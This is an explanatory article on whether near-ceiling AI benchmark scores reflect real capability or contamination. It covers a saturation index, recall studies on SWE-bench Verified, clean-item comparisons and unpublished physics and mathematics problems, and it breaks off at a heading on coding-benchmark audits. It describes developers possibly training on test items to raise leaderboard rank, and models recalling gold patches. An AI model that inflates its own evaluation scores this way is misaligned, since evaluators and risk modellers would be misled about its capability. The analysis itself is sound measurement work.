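# Telling genuine capability saturation from contamination-inflated benchmark scores

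## What a ceiling score is and how risk models use it

An AI benchmark is a standardized set of tasks that researchers use to measure and compare what AI models can do. Each question or task in a benchmark is an item, and a model's score is usually the percentage of items it gets right. GPQA Diamond, for example, consists of 198 multiple-choice science questions that experts in the subject answer correctly and most other people do not. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a language model the company announced in April 2026, lists GPQA Diamond scores from 91.3% to 94.5% for four leading models. These are ceiling scores, meaning they are so close to the highest attainable score that they leave little room to show further improvement.

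A model can reach a benchmark's ceiling because it can do the tasks or because the answers were in its training data. Many people who estimate the risks of AI systems use benchmark scores to measure capability, so a score that overstates a model's ability distorts their estimate of its risk.

### Training data and leaked answers

A language model learns from a very large body of text, called its training data. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) puts the training data for Claude Opus 5 at more than 10 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The sources include Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and GitHub and Hugging Face, where people share code and datasets. Anthropic also crawls the web itself, obtains private collections, uses the chats of customers who allow it, and adds text written by other AI models.

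A model's training cutoff is the date after which no data entered its training. Training data combines datasets that end at different times. Some of the data for Claude Opus 5, for example, dates from July 2026, the month Anthropic released the model. The latest end date is the one that matters when judging whether a model could have seen a test. A post-cutoff item is one first published after that date, so it cannot have been in the training data.

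Contamination is the presence of benchmark items or their answers, verbatim or reworded, in a model's training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes four ways it happens. Crawlers copy the benchmark's files from a public repository. They also collect blog posts, teaching materials and written solutions that keep the structure of a problem without reproducing its wording. Developers may fine-tune a model (train it further on a smaller collection of examples) on question-and-answer sets that contain benchmark-like material. Some may also include the items deliberately to raise their leaderboard ranking.

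Reworded items are the hardest to keep out, since filters mostly look for matching strings of words and a paraphrase has few of them. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) cites an experiment in which training on rephrased test items brought a fairly small model to the level of GPT-4, a far larger one. Anthropic filtered the training data for Claude Opus 4.5, but rephrased questions from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, stayed in, along with official solutions and AI-written answers. On one AIME question, the model's working ended in the sum 27,903 + 32,768, which is 60,671, but the model gave the correct answer, 237.

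Anthropic took this as a sign of memorization, which means answering an item by recalling it or its solution from training instead of working it out. Contamination makes memorization possible but does not guarantee it. A model may retain nothing of an item that appeared once among trillions of training tokens, or it may be able to solve the item without recalling it.

Angulo and colleagues use the word contamination more broadly. They include cases where the training data held only the documents used to write an item, the outcome of an event it asks about, or a great many items built on the same pattern. They also include models that look up the answer during the test. The narrower sense is more useful for telling recall from ability, because a model that has learned from a question's sources may well know the subject.

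### Saturation and the saturation index

Once several models have ceiling scores on a benchmark, it is little use for comparing them. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) define a benchmark as saturated when the best models are statistically indistinguishable and their performance approaches the benchmark's ceiling, which the researchers infer from the scores observed so far. If the best models are indistinguishable but still far from the ceiling, the benchmark has stagnated. Stagnation can end when a new kind of model arrives. Akhtar and Reuel's (2026) conference slides for the paper give the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI V1 as an example. The definition of saturation doesn't use human performance, since models that have all passed the human level may still differ measurably from one another.

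To put a number on saturation, Akhtar and colleagues start from the margin of error of a single score. For a score s, written as a fraction, on a benchmark of n items, the standard error is

SE(s) = √( s(1 − s) / n_eff ), with n_eff = n^α

With α = 1, this is the textbook formula for the error of a percentage. The paper's default is α = 0.5, which replaces the number of items with its square root. Benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and using the full count would make the errors for the largest ones so small that they would hardly ever count as saturated.

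The next step compares the best score, s₁, with the k-th best, s_k (k is normally 5). The normalized range R is the gap between them divided by the standard error of that gap:

R = (s₁ − s_k) / √( SE(s₁)² + SE(s_k)² )

The saturation index is then S = exp(−R²). It is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise and falls towards 0 as the gap grows. Akhtar and colleagues label values below 0.01 very low, 0.01 to 0.3 low, 0.3 to 0.7 moderate, 0.7 to 0.9 high, and above 0.9 very high.

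On GPQA Diamond, for example, Claude Mythos Preview scores 94.5%, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 94.3%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 92.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 91.3%. With four models, k is 4, and the gap between the highest and lowest scores is 3.2 percentage points, or about six of the 198 questions.

| α | n_eff | Standard error of the gap | R | S | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.363 | 0.09 | 0.99 | very high |
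| 0.5 | 14.1 | 0.097 | 0.33 | 0.90 | high |
| 1 | 198 | 0.026 | 1.24 | 0.21 | low |

The same four scores earn three different labels, and the value for α = 0.5 (0.896 before rounding) only just misses "very high". Yet the conventional test for a difference has the same result throughout. Two scores count as distinguishable at the 95% level only if R exceeds 1.96, and even with the full 198 questions R is 1.24. An R of 1.96 corresponds to an S of about 0.02, so most of the "low" band consists of benchmarks whose top models are statistically indistinguishable. The index is a fair way to order benchmarks but a poor basis for calling any one of them saturated. In Akhtar and colleagues' own sensitivity check, changing α from 0.5 to 1 hardly moved the ranking of their benchmarks (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of the benchmarks kept their label.

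It also leaves out half of the definition, because it uses the best observed score as the ceiling and so doesn't measure how close the scores are to 100%. Four models with scores ranging from 50.0% to 53.2% on a 198-item test would get an S of 0.97, higher than the real GPQA Diamond figure. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge this and warn against treating a tight cluster of low scores as a sign that the task is solved.

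With those reservations, saturation is common. Of the 60 text benchmarks in the study, 29 had a high or very high index. Older benchmarks and those with smaller test sets tended to have a higher index, and private test sets were no less saturated than public ones. The index cannot show whether models solved the items or remembered them, because its only inputs, two scores and a count of items, are the same in both cases. Angulo and colleagues compare this to two students who both get 92% on an exam, one by reasoning through it and the other by having seen the answer key.

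### Capability as an input to risk models

A capability covariate is the capability measure that a risk model uses as an explanatory variable. A risk regression fits some measure of risk against that covariate. In the simplest case, the fit is a straight line, risk = a + b × capability. The researcher estimates a and b from models whose capability and risk are already on record, then uses the line to predict a new model's risk from its capability.

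Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, built a covariate of this kind from GPQA Diamond and MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic and professional subjects. They put the two scores on a common scale and averaged them. Among 21 models from 2024 and 2025, those with higher averages tended to do worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (rank correlation −0.44).

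They also used the same average as a control. The average correlated at +0.60 with success on simulated retail customer-service tasks, so a safety benchmark might appear to predict that success merely because capable models do well on both. To check, they predicted each model's safety rank and task-success rank from its capability rank, then correlated the residuals. They found no remaining association for any of three safety benchmarks, though with about 20 models they could have reliably detected only a large one. An error in the capability scores would affect both kinds of result.

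Regressions need records of harm, and few exist for attacks that involve AI, so some risk models rely on expert judgement instead. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine types of cyberattack. Each model combines the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does. The models represent AI capability with scores on two cybersecurity benchmarks, BountyBench and Cybench. Cybench is a set of 40 challenges from hacking competitions.

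The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), explains how to convert a benchmark score into a probability. The researchers order the tasks by difficulty and ask experts how likely an event would be if attackers had a model that could do every task up to a given point. They then interpolate between the answers to get a curve relating benchmark performance to risk. In seven of the nine scenarios, current AI at the time raised the estimated risk above the level without AI, and an AI that could reliably do every task raised it considerably further. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures. An earlier pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), also concluded that models that saturate Cybench would give attackers meaningful help.

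By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had solved all 35 Cybench challenges that Anthropic ran, in each of ten attempts, and Anthropic concluded that the benchmark was no longer informative about the most advanced models. A risk curve based on Cybench therefore assigns the same risk to every stronger model, and would assign it to a model that had merely memorized published solutions. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* excludes saturated benchmarks at the outset because they cannot distinguish between stronger models. It attributes saturation to both general capability growth and training on benchmark data.

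Even below a perfect score, equal increases in success rate do not mean equal increases in ability. A straight line fitted to success rates can also go above 100%, which is impossible for a rate. Statisticians therefore often convert a rate p to its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 at 50%, about 2.2 at 90% and about 4.6 at 99%. NIST, the US standards institute, has analyzed results from 22 language models on GPQA Diamond and two other benchmarks using generalized linear mixed models, a family of regressions that commonly uses this scale for pass-or-fail results.

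The log-odds scale spreads out scores near the ceiling. Going from 91.3% to 94.5% cuts the failure rate from 8.7% to 5.5% and adds 0.49 to the log-odds, while the same 3.2-point gain from 50% adds only 0.13. The scale also spreads out the errors in those scores. On a 198-item test, one more correct answer adds about 0.02 near the middle and 0.10 near 94.5%, whether the model reasoned its way to that answer or remembered it. A score of 100% has no finite log-odds. Ranks, which Wang and colleagues used, avoid that problem, but the order of the top models then depends on a handful of questions.

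These problems matter because they affect the models that risk regressions are meant to assess. A risk regression uses data from older models with a track record to predict the risk of a new one, often before release. The new model is usually among the most capable, so its scores are among the closest to the ceiling. Combining many benchmarks into a capability index, one number per model, does not remove the difficulty. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview's index had a wide margin of error because few benchmarks were hard enough for it.

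*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports a simulation of the problem. The researchers kept only items that the three best models of the preceding half-year had all solved, and looked only at correct solutions by 16 newer models. With scores alone, the best estimate of a newer model's capability was the older group's average. Having a language model compare the written solutions in pairs cut the prediction error about fivefold, so how models solve the items still provides a good deal of information about their capability. However, the method was not dependable, since in a test on earlier data it underestimated the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

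### Three explanations of a ceiling score

A model's near-maximum score has three main possible explanations, and more than one can hold for the same benchmark. The most skeptical is that the score largely reflects leaked answers. If so, the items or their solutions were in the training data, the model recalls them, and it would do noticeably worse on equivalent unseen items.

The opposite view is that the scores are roughly accurate. On this view, the models can do the tasks, and although copies of many items were in the training data, removing their influence would change the results little.

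The remaining explanation involves the test itself and how developers prepare for it. Some items have wrong answer keys or faulty grading. Anthropic, for example, found that its earlier Cybench results had counted successful submissions as failures. If 5 items in 100 are broken, a fully capable model that failed all of them would score 95%, which is the clean ceiling for that test. Developers can also raise a score through benchmark-targeted training, either by training on material that resembles the benchmark or by choosing the version of a model that scores best on it. This can raise the score more than the ability it is supposed to measure, even if no test items enter the training data.

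## The view that ceiling scores largely reflect leaked test answers

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of whether AI models can fix bugs in real software. OpenAI had put the benchmark together itself, and it urged other developers to drop it too. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), it argued that higher scores no longer reflected meaningful improvement at software development and increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. OpenAI expected this exposure to help even a model that hadn't memorized the answers.

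### How SWE-bench Verified works

SWE-bench items come from GitHub, where users of open-source software report bugs and request changes in posts called issues. The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, has 2,294 items from 12 Python projects, including Django, a framework for building websites. Each item pairs an issue with the fix the project's developers adopted, called the gold patch. The model receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and must write its own change. That change must pass two sets of tests, which the model never sees. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is resolved. The second set passes on the old code and should still pass after the change, so it catches damage to the rest of the program.

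In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the items, with three engineers per item. It kept 500 whose descriptions and tests seemed sound, and these make up SWE-bench Verified.

The issues, gold patches and tests are public. Since the developers added each gold patch to their project, later copies of the code often contain the answer. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) examined six bug-fixing benchmarks, including this one, and found more than half of the patches still present in the projects' code. A model can therefore learn an answer from an ordinary copy of Django without encountering the benchmark.

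### OpenAI's evidence

In the six months before the announcement, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI found that many of the remaining failures came from faulty tests that reject correct fixes. Yet GPT-5.2 had passed 31 items that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve.

In one of OpenAI's examples, the tests for a Django item require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that this parameter was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2". Django 4.1 did introduce it, and OpenAI concluded that the model knew the release notes. OpenAI thinks exposure raises scores because a model that remembers the later version can pass such an item, while a good programmer who knows only the issue will probably fail.

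The 31 items are worth 6.2 percentage points, which is roughly how much recall could add on faulty items. The figure is rough because a model may sometimes guess what a test requires rather than recall it. Recall could also help on items with sound tests.

To see how widespread the problem was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every item. OpenAI deliberately excluded reasoning models and acknowledged that the three models probably differ in capability. GPT-5 received each item's ID, description, gold patch and tests, and had 15 turns to draw out details. It adapted to earlier answers and could vary its questions, the model's standing instructions and the opening words of the model's reply. After each turn, a judge model assessed how much new information about the item had appeared and rated the contamination from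 "none" to "strong". Another judge checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away in the strong cases. OpenAI's staff then reviewed the published examples.

Gemini 3 Flash produced the clearest example. Given only the ID of a Django item, it described the bug, which let usernames end in a line break, and wrote out the gold patch, including the corrected pattern for valid usernames and the line numbers of the change.

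GPT-5.2 received an ID and part of an issue's title, which said that a login function shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. It named the right class and method and reproduced the two lines the developers had added, including a check for a missing password that the prompt hadn't mentioned. OpenAI calls this the exact gold patch, but GPT-5.2 put the lines before the code that looks for a username supplied under another name, while the developers had put them after it. GPT-5.2's placement would reject some valid logins.

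GPT-5 prompted Claude Opus 4.5 about an item from Astropy, an astronomy library, and mentioned what the fix was meant to stop. Opus named the file and method, then quoted a comment and four lines of code verbatim. The gold patch deletes those lines. Opus had therefore recalled the code from before the fix, which every model can read during the test.

These examples are good evidence that all three models had seen some of the items or the code around them. However, OpenAI doesn't report how many items received each rating or estimate how many points recall adds to a score. A questioner that has the solution can also steer a model towards it, and the safeguard against this was another model that judged whether the questioner had helped too much. A model that can recite a fix may also be able to work it out unaided, so measuring the inflation requires estimating what the model would have scored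 without the exposure.

The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* also raised a possible strategic motive, since a contaminated benchmark can inflate the scores of OpenAI's rivals. But OpenAI's own model was among those that showed recall, and outside researchers have also found recall. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic instead screened the benchmark for signs of memorization and left the flagged items out of its headline scores.

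### Independent evidence of recall

Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, tested recall by giving ten OpenAI and Anthropic models a project's name and the text of an issue, but no code, and asking which file needed changing. OpenAI's o3 did best, naming a correct file for 76% of the items in SWE-bench Verified. Because some issues mention the file, they also calculated accuracy for just the issues without file paths or import statements. On those, o3 was right for 70% of the Verified items, 50% of more recent issues from the same projects, and 47% of issues from seven other popular projects.

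They also deleted the functions that each gold patch changes and asked models to rewrite them from the issue and the rest of the file. In the functions Claude 4 Opus wrote, 34.9% of five-token sequences matched the real code on Verified, compared with 18.2% on the more recent issues. In a final test, models had to continue the code from the point just before each change. The share of items in which a model reproduced at least one changed passage exactly ranged from 11.7% for o3-mini to 31.6% for Claude 4 Opus.

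The gap between older and newer issues from the same projects suggests exposure, because general familiarity with a project should help with both. But part of the gap may arise because files move as a project develops, so a model's knowledge of the layout goes out of date. The continuation test had no comparison set, and some short changes are easy to guess. None of the experiments measured how often models solve items, and in the real test a model can find the right file by searching.

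Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, counted the affected items. Human experts divided each issue into pieces and revealed them to a model one at a time, starting with the most general. They compared its replies with the gold patch and tests, which the model couldn't see. Every model showed clear signs of recalling more than 65% of the items. These signs were often the names of affected files or functions, or the idea behind the fix, which a capable model might sometimes infer. For more than 18% of the items, the model recalled parts of the patch or the tests.

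### How many points recall adds

The most direct way to estimate the inflation is to give the same model newer issues. For *SWE-bench Goes Live!*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) collected 1,319 issues opened since January 2024. With the same software and settings, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 43.20% of SWE-bench Verified and 19.25% of the new set.

This drop reflects both exposure and difficulty. Engineers had removed unclear and unfair items from Verified, while an automatic process built the new set from 93 projects. Unfamiliar projects explain little of the difference, since the model solved only 22.96% of the new issues from projects in the original SWE-bench. Its success rate also showed no clear trend by issue date. If exposure were the main cause, one would expect the model to solve a larger share of the issues from early 2024 than of the latest ones, because a model released in February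 2025 is more likely to have seen the earlier fixes.

OpenAI recommended *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. Leading models initially solved 23% of Pro, against more than 70% of Verified, but Pro's items require larger changes across several files, so this gap, too, may partly reflect harder tasks rather than leaked answers.

Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-rebench*, ran seven open models five times each on SWE-bench Verified and on issues from March and April 2025. All seven did worse on the newer issues, though the researchers acknowledge that some of these may be unsolvable from the description alone. Comparing two versions of one model largely avoids this problem, because both face the same items. The March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 solved 39.7% of Verified, 4.5 points more than the December version. On the newer issues, it solved 21.3%,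 against 21.9% for the December version. The improvement on Verified did not carry over to the newer issues, although the results vary enough between runs to hide a small gain. Either contamination or benchmark-targeted training could produce this pattern.

Chen and colleagues kept the Verified items but disguised the code. Their software renames files, classes and functions (Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`), reorders definitions, rewrites code near the bug without changing what it does, and rewords the issue. With all these changes, DeepSeek-v4-Flash fell from 72.8% to 66.8%, GPT 5.1 from 44.6% to 36.2% and GPT-5.4-mini from 46.8% to 35.6%. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite fell 14.4 points, but the researchers tested it only on the 300 items with the strongest signs of recall. Renaming caused most of the drop. On its own, it lowered the other three models' scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points,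 while rewording the issue lowered them by at most 2.0.

New names may simply make code harder to follow. To check this, the researchers tested GPT-5.4-mini on 110 issues that appeared after its release, and it solved 19 of them both with and without renaming. That result supports their interpretation but doesn't settle it. If renaming had reduced the model's success by about a quarter, as it did on Verified, the model would have solved 14 or 15 issues, and a difference that small can arise by chance. Renaming also prevents a model from using its ordinary familiarity with Django, which a professional programmer would use too, so the measured drop includes more than the effect of leaked answers.

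Wu and colleagues instead divided the benchmark into items whose answers a model had probably seen and items whose answers it probably hadn't. They first checked whether a project was in the training data by having the model complete rare fragments of its code. They then checked whether the gold patch, or equivalent code, was still in the project at the model's training cutoff. They classed an item as contaminated if both were true. On three open models with known training data, this method separated contaminated from clean items with an AUC of about 0.9, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

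The ten best entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard as of October 2025 had success rates 5.2% to 11.8% lower, in relative terms, on clean items than on the full benchmark. The success rate of GPT-4, released in 2023, was 42.5% lower.

The clean items are also harder, however. For the Claude 4 models, 15% of them would take a person more than an hour, compared with 9% of the full benchmark. Wu and colleagues also give results by difficulty, so it is possible to reweight the clean items to match the full benchmark's mix:

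| Model | All 500 items | Clean items | Clean items, reweighted | Remaining drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 22.4% | 12.9% | 15.0% | 7.4 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 47.2% | 33.3% | 36.0% | 11.2 |
| Claude 3.7 (February 2025) | 63.2% | 53.9% | 56.8% | 6.4 |
| Claude 4 (May 2025) | 76.8% | 70.1% | 73.9% | 2.9 |
| Doubao-Seed (May 2025) | 78.8% | 74.7% | 77.6% | 1.2 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 71.8% | 64.4% | 67.7% | 4.1 |

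Difficulty explains more than half of the drop for Claude 4 and ByteDance's Doubao-Seed. The three newest models have only 149 to 174 clean items each, so their remaining drops are within sampling error. Wu and colleagues conclude that the benchmark still reflects genuine progress, because higher-scoring models tend to lose less on clean items.

The true inflation could be larger than these figures. The method checks for answers only in the code as it stood at the training cutoff, but a model could also have learned the answer to a supposedly clean item from an earlier copy of the project, a discussion of the issue or the benchmark's own files. The leaderboard entries also predate the models that OpenAI questioned.

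Inflation of one to four points would explain only a small part of a score above 70%. But the best score rose by six points in the half-year before OpenAI's announcement, so differences in exposure that shift scores by this much could explain much of the apparent progress between one leading model and the next.

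## The view that models at the ceiling can do the tasks

Akhtar and colleagues compared 60 benchmarks and didn't find that those with secret questions saturate less than public ones. That difference should appear if leaked answers explained most ceiling scores. People who think ceiling scores are roughly accurate can cite this result, but the problems that AI models have solved without a published answer to learn from are better evidence.

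### Public and private benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues included only text benchmarks. They took most of them from major developers' technical reports and added two from a search of highly cited papers. A group of 23 researchers recorded 14 properties of each benchmark, including whether its questions and answers are public. A second reviewer checked each benchmark's entries before a final audit for inconsistencies between benchmarks.

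A benchmark's age could distort the comparison, because older benchmarks tend to be more saturated. The saturation index was high or very high for 43% of benchmarks released in the past two years and 55% of those more than five years old, although this trend was not statistically significant. The researchers therefore checked whether the groups they compared were of similar age. Multilingual benchmarks, for example, looked less saturated than English-only ones but were 16 months younger on average. Public and private benchmarks were similar in age, so it was reasonable to compare them directly. The researchers also fitted a regression that included age, the number of items and several other properties. Neither analysis found that keeping a test set private had a reliable effect on saturation. In their conference slides, Akhtar and colleagues say that private test sets have "no protective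 effect" once the general character of the questions becomes known.

The data are too limited to support that conclusion, because only 8 of the 60 benchmarks were private. With 29 benchmarks saturated overall, Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, would have given a significant result only if none of the eight were saturated. If keeping a benchmark private halved its chance of saturation, from 50% to 25%, all eight would be unsaturated only about one time in ten, so the study would usually have missed even this large effect. Comparing the index values themselves is more sensitive, but if their standard deviation is 0.3, a study of this size can reliably detect only a difference of at least about 0.3 between the two groups' averages.

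Even the count of eight private benchmarks depends on how we classify those that publish some questions and withhold others. If only four counted as private, Fisher's test could not give a significant result even if none of the four were saturated.

Another problem with the comparison is that the saturation index can be high at any level of performance. LiveBench, which regularly adds new questions to limit contamination, has an index of 0.99 even though the best models score only about 79% on it. A private benchmark can therefore count as saturated while models still fail many of its items.

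Finally, keeping test questions secret protects only against leaks. Akhtar and colleagues themselves suspect that scores converge when developers repeatedly optimize for a fixed style of test, which can happen even if the questions stay secret. A larger study with the same result would be evidence against leaked answers as the main cause of saturation, but it would be equally consistent with benchmark-targeted training and real ability.

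### Problems with no published answer

A more direct test is to give models hard problems whose answers have never been published. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 such problems from specialists in theoretical physics. Each problem had to be relevant to current research, with an answer that was easy to check and hard to guess. An expert in the right specialty could solve a typical one in about a day or less.

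Some problems came from the contributors' research notes. More often, a contributor took a calculation from a recent paper and changed its conditions so that the old answer no longer applied. One problem adapts a published calculation about a black string, an extended relative of a black hole, from five spacetime dimensions to four. The solver has to find or remember the original method, rederive the equations and solve them numerically. The work took one of the original paper's authors about a day.

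The researchers turned every answer into numbers so that software could grade it. They ran five AI agents, which are language models with tools for tasks such as writing and running code. Each agent attempted all the problems once with web search and once without.

| Agent | Solved with web search (of 50) | Solved without web search (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 46 | 46 |
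| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

GPT-6 Astra's run with web search cost about $2.30 per problem. The one problem it missed was to find a differential equation that would produce a given curve. No agent solved it, and Chandra and colleagues acknowledge its wording is somewhat imprecise. With 50 problems and a single run, the 95% confidence interval for Astra's success rate is about 89% to just under 100%.

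Leaked answers are an unlikely explanation for this result, but the researchers could not rule them out, because some contributors had used AI tools while working on their solutions and developers train on some of their customers' chats. The strongest evidence against a leak comes from several problems on which Astra at first seemed wrong. When the contributors checked, they found subtle errors in their own solutions. A model repeating leaked solutions would have repeated those errors, but Astra's answers agreed with the corrected ones.

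The agents did rely heavily on another kind of memory, their recall of published physics. Together, the five agents gave 177 correct answers out of 250 with web search and 174 without it, even though many problems need detailed formulas from papers that the agents could not look up offline. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorized large parts of the physics literature. This differs from contamination in the narrow sense, because physicists also use published formulas and knowing them does not supply the answer. On the black string problem, Gemini and GLM had web search but applied the paper's five-dimensional formulas unchanged and got the wrong answer.

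Chandra and colleagues call these "turn-the-crank" problems, meaning that known techniques can solve them. Open problems in mathematics are a harder test, because nobody knows in advance which technique will work. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He placed the points on a square grid and obtained about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs, where c is a positive constant. The exponent falls towards 1 as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that the same is true of every arrangement.

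An internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in 2026. It showed that, for infinitely many values of n, some arrangement has at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a positive constant that does not depend on n. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom, Gowers and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified proof that mathematicians have verified. It reports that the model produced the mathematics in one shot, and that people then worked with OpenAI's Codex to improve the explanation. One new idea was to build the point sets from number systems of ever higher degree. The model could not have found this answer in its training data, because the question was still open and Erdős had conjectured the opposite.

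*Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes another system that later reached much the same argument. Many AI agents work on a problem over successive rounds and pass on partial results, objections and failed attempts. Using Gemini 3.1 Pro without internet access, the system took 15 rounds to produce a 22-page draft with the same central structure as OpenAI's solution. Gemini 3.1 Pro is unlikely to have trained on the disproof, because it was already in Anthropic's April 2026 comparison, a month before the paper by Alon and colleagues. The researchers already knew that the conjecture was false, which may have influenced how they set up the run. Still, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which has a ceiling score of 94.3% on GPQA Diamond, could contribute to research-level mathematics.

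Besides the unit distance problem, Chandra and colleagues credit AI agents with solving the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, about the equations of fluid flow, and the "dying percolation conjecture" in probability theory. These successes show what the best systems can do, but not how often they do it, because a published solution doesn't show how many other problems the system failed to solve. *TheoPhysEval* is more informative about reliability because it reports every attempt.

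### Why exposure need not raise a score

A model may have seen a test item and still be able to solve it unaided. Leaked answers raise a score only on items the model would otherwise fail, so a stronger model has less to gain from them. A complete answer key adds at most 10 points for a model that can solve 90 items out of 100, but could add 70 for one that can solve 30. This would help explain why higher-scoring models tended to lose less when Wu and colleagues restricted SWE-bench Verified to clean items.

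Exposure to benchmark questions can also have little lasting effect on accuracy. For *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), researchers inserted benchmark questions with their correct answers into a model's training data, repeating some 4 times and others 12, 36 or 144 times. They held back 10,000 questions for comparison. Accuracy rose more on questions that were repeated more often, but the effect could fade as training continued. A single early copy of a question may therefore matter much less than repeated copies near the end of training.

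*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports what happens when the exposure is heavy and recent. The researchers fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on three different collections of examples and tested it on six mathematics and science benchmarks. These are its average score and its results on three of the six:

| Fine-tuning data | Average of six | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | Minerva Math |
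|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 clean examples | 42.5% | 21.7% | 77.5% | 34.0% |
| 10,000 clean examples, plus every test item three times | 53.3% | 40.0% | 77.5% | 44.5% |
| 1.2 million clean examples | 61.2% | 60.0% | 92.5% | 37.5% |

Training on the test items inflated the average by 10.8 points, but the model still failed 60% of the AIME 2025 questions after training on each of them three times. On AMC 2023, another mathematics competition, where the first version already did well, training on the test items did not raise the score. The version trained on 1.2 million clean examples had the highest average without seeing any of the test items. But the contaminated version beat it by seven points on Minerva Math, which shows that exposure can make a weaker model outscore a stronger one.

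The way models handle rewording is some further evidence that their ability is real. Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) tested several models with paraphrased questions and other variations in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*. The better a model did on a task, the more consistent its answers were across versions. A model that relied on recognizing exact wording should become less reliable when the wording changes.

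This relationship is partly arithmetic, however, because a model that gets 95% right on both the original and the reworded questions must get at least 90% of them right in both forms. A paraphrase also usually has the same answer as the original, so a model that has memorized the solution may still match it to the reworded question. This result is therefore better evidence against word-for-word recall than against contamination in general.

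Another weakness of the argument from strong generalization is that large models are also better at using what they have seen. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes between storing test examples and exploiting them to raise a score. It cites earlier experiments in which exploitation increased with model size and the number of repetitions. *When Large Language Models Know the Table* (2025), a study of benchmarks built from tables of data, likewise found that contamination tends to be more visible in larger models. The most capable models are thus the best equipped to use leaked answers, even though they need them least, and ceiling scores alone don't show whether ability or leaked answers contributed more.

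*When Large Language Models Know the Table* also argues that contamination is a problem even when it produces no measurable gain, because a benchmark is supposed to contain unseen examples. That is a fair objection to calling the result a test of generalization. But when the score is used to estimate risk, the size of the error matters more than whether the model saw the data. The study's tests could detect whether a model knew a dataset, but could not measure how much that knowledge contributed to its score.

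### From ability in a field to a particular score

A model could score 95% by solving 90% of the items and recalling the answers to half of the rest, or by solving 50% and recalling the answers to nine-tenths of the rest. The 49 correct answers in *TheoPhysEval* make the second explanation very unlikely for GPT-6 Astra on a test of ordinary physics questions, but they can't be used to detect smaller errors. A model with a true score of 88% on GPQA Diamond and one with a true score of 94.5% could both do very well on *TheoPhysEval*, though the first fails more than twice as many GPQA items. The difference between them is 0.85 on the log-odds scale, compared with 0.49 between the first and fourth of the leading models in April 2026.

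The conditions also differ, because agents in *TheoPhysEval* could write and run programs and had up to eight hours for most problems. A model may be able to do considerably more with these resources than its score on a benchmark that allows one attempt without tools would suggest. Skill at physics calculations also doesn't confirm a score on Cybench or any other test of hacking ability. Even within physics, Chandra and colleagues caution that solving well-defined problems is only one part of research, and that the agents they have used are poor at choosing interesting questions or changing direction when a problem is too hard.

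This evidence supports the scores of weaker models least. GLM 5.3 solved fewer than half as many problems as Astra when both had web search, so Astra's success does not show that GLM's score on a public benchmark is genuine. Weaker models' scores can also be inflated more, as GPT-4's large drop on the clean items in SWE-bench Verified suggests. The slope of a risk regression comes from older models, most of them weaker than today's best, so their scores need checking even if the newest model's ability is not in doubt.

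## The view that flawed items and benchmark-targeted training explain the scores

The third view holds that faulty grading and benchmark-targeted training explain much of what others attribute to memorization or ability. Hidden tests on coding benchmarks often reject correct fixes or accept faulty ones, but the debate over memorization and ability usually assumes that correct answers pass and wrong ones fail.

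### OpenAI's audits of two coding benchmarks

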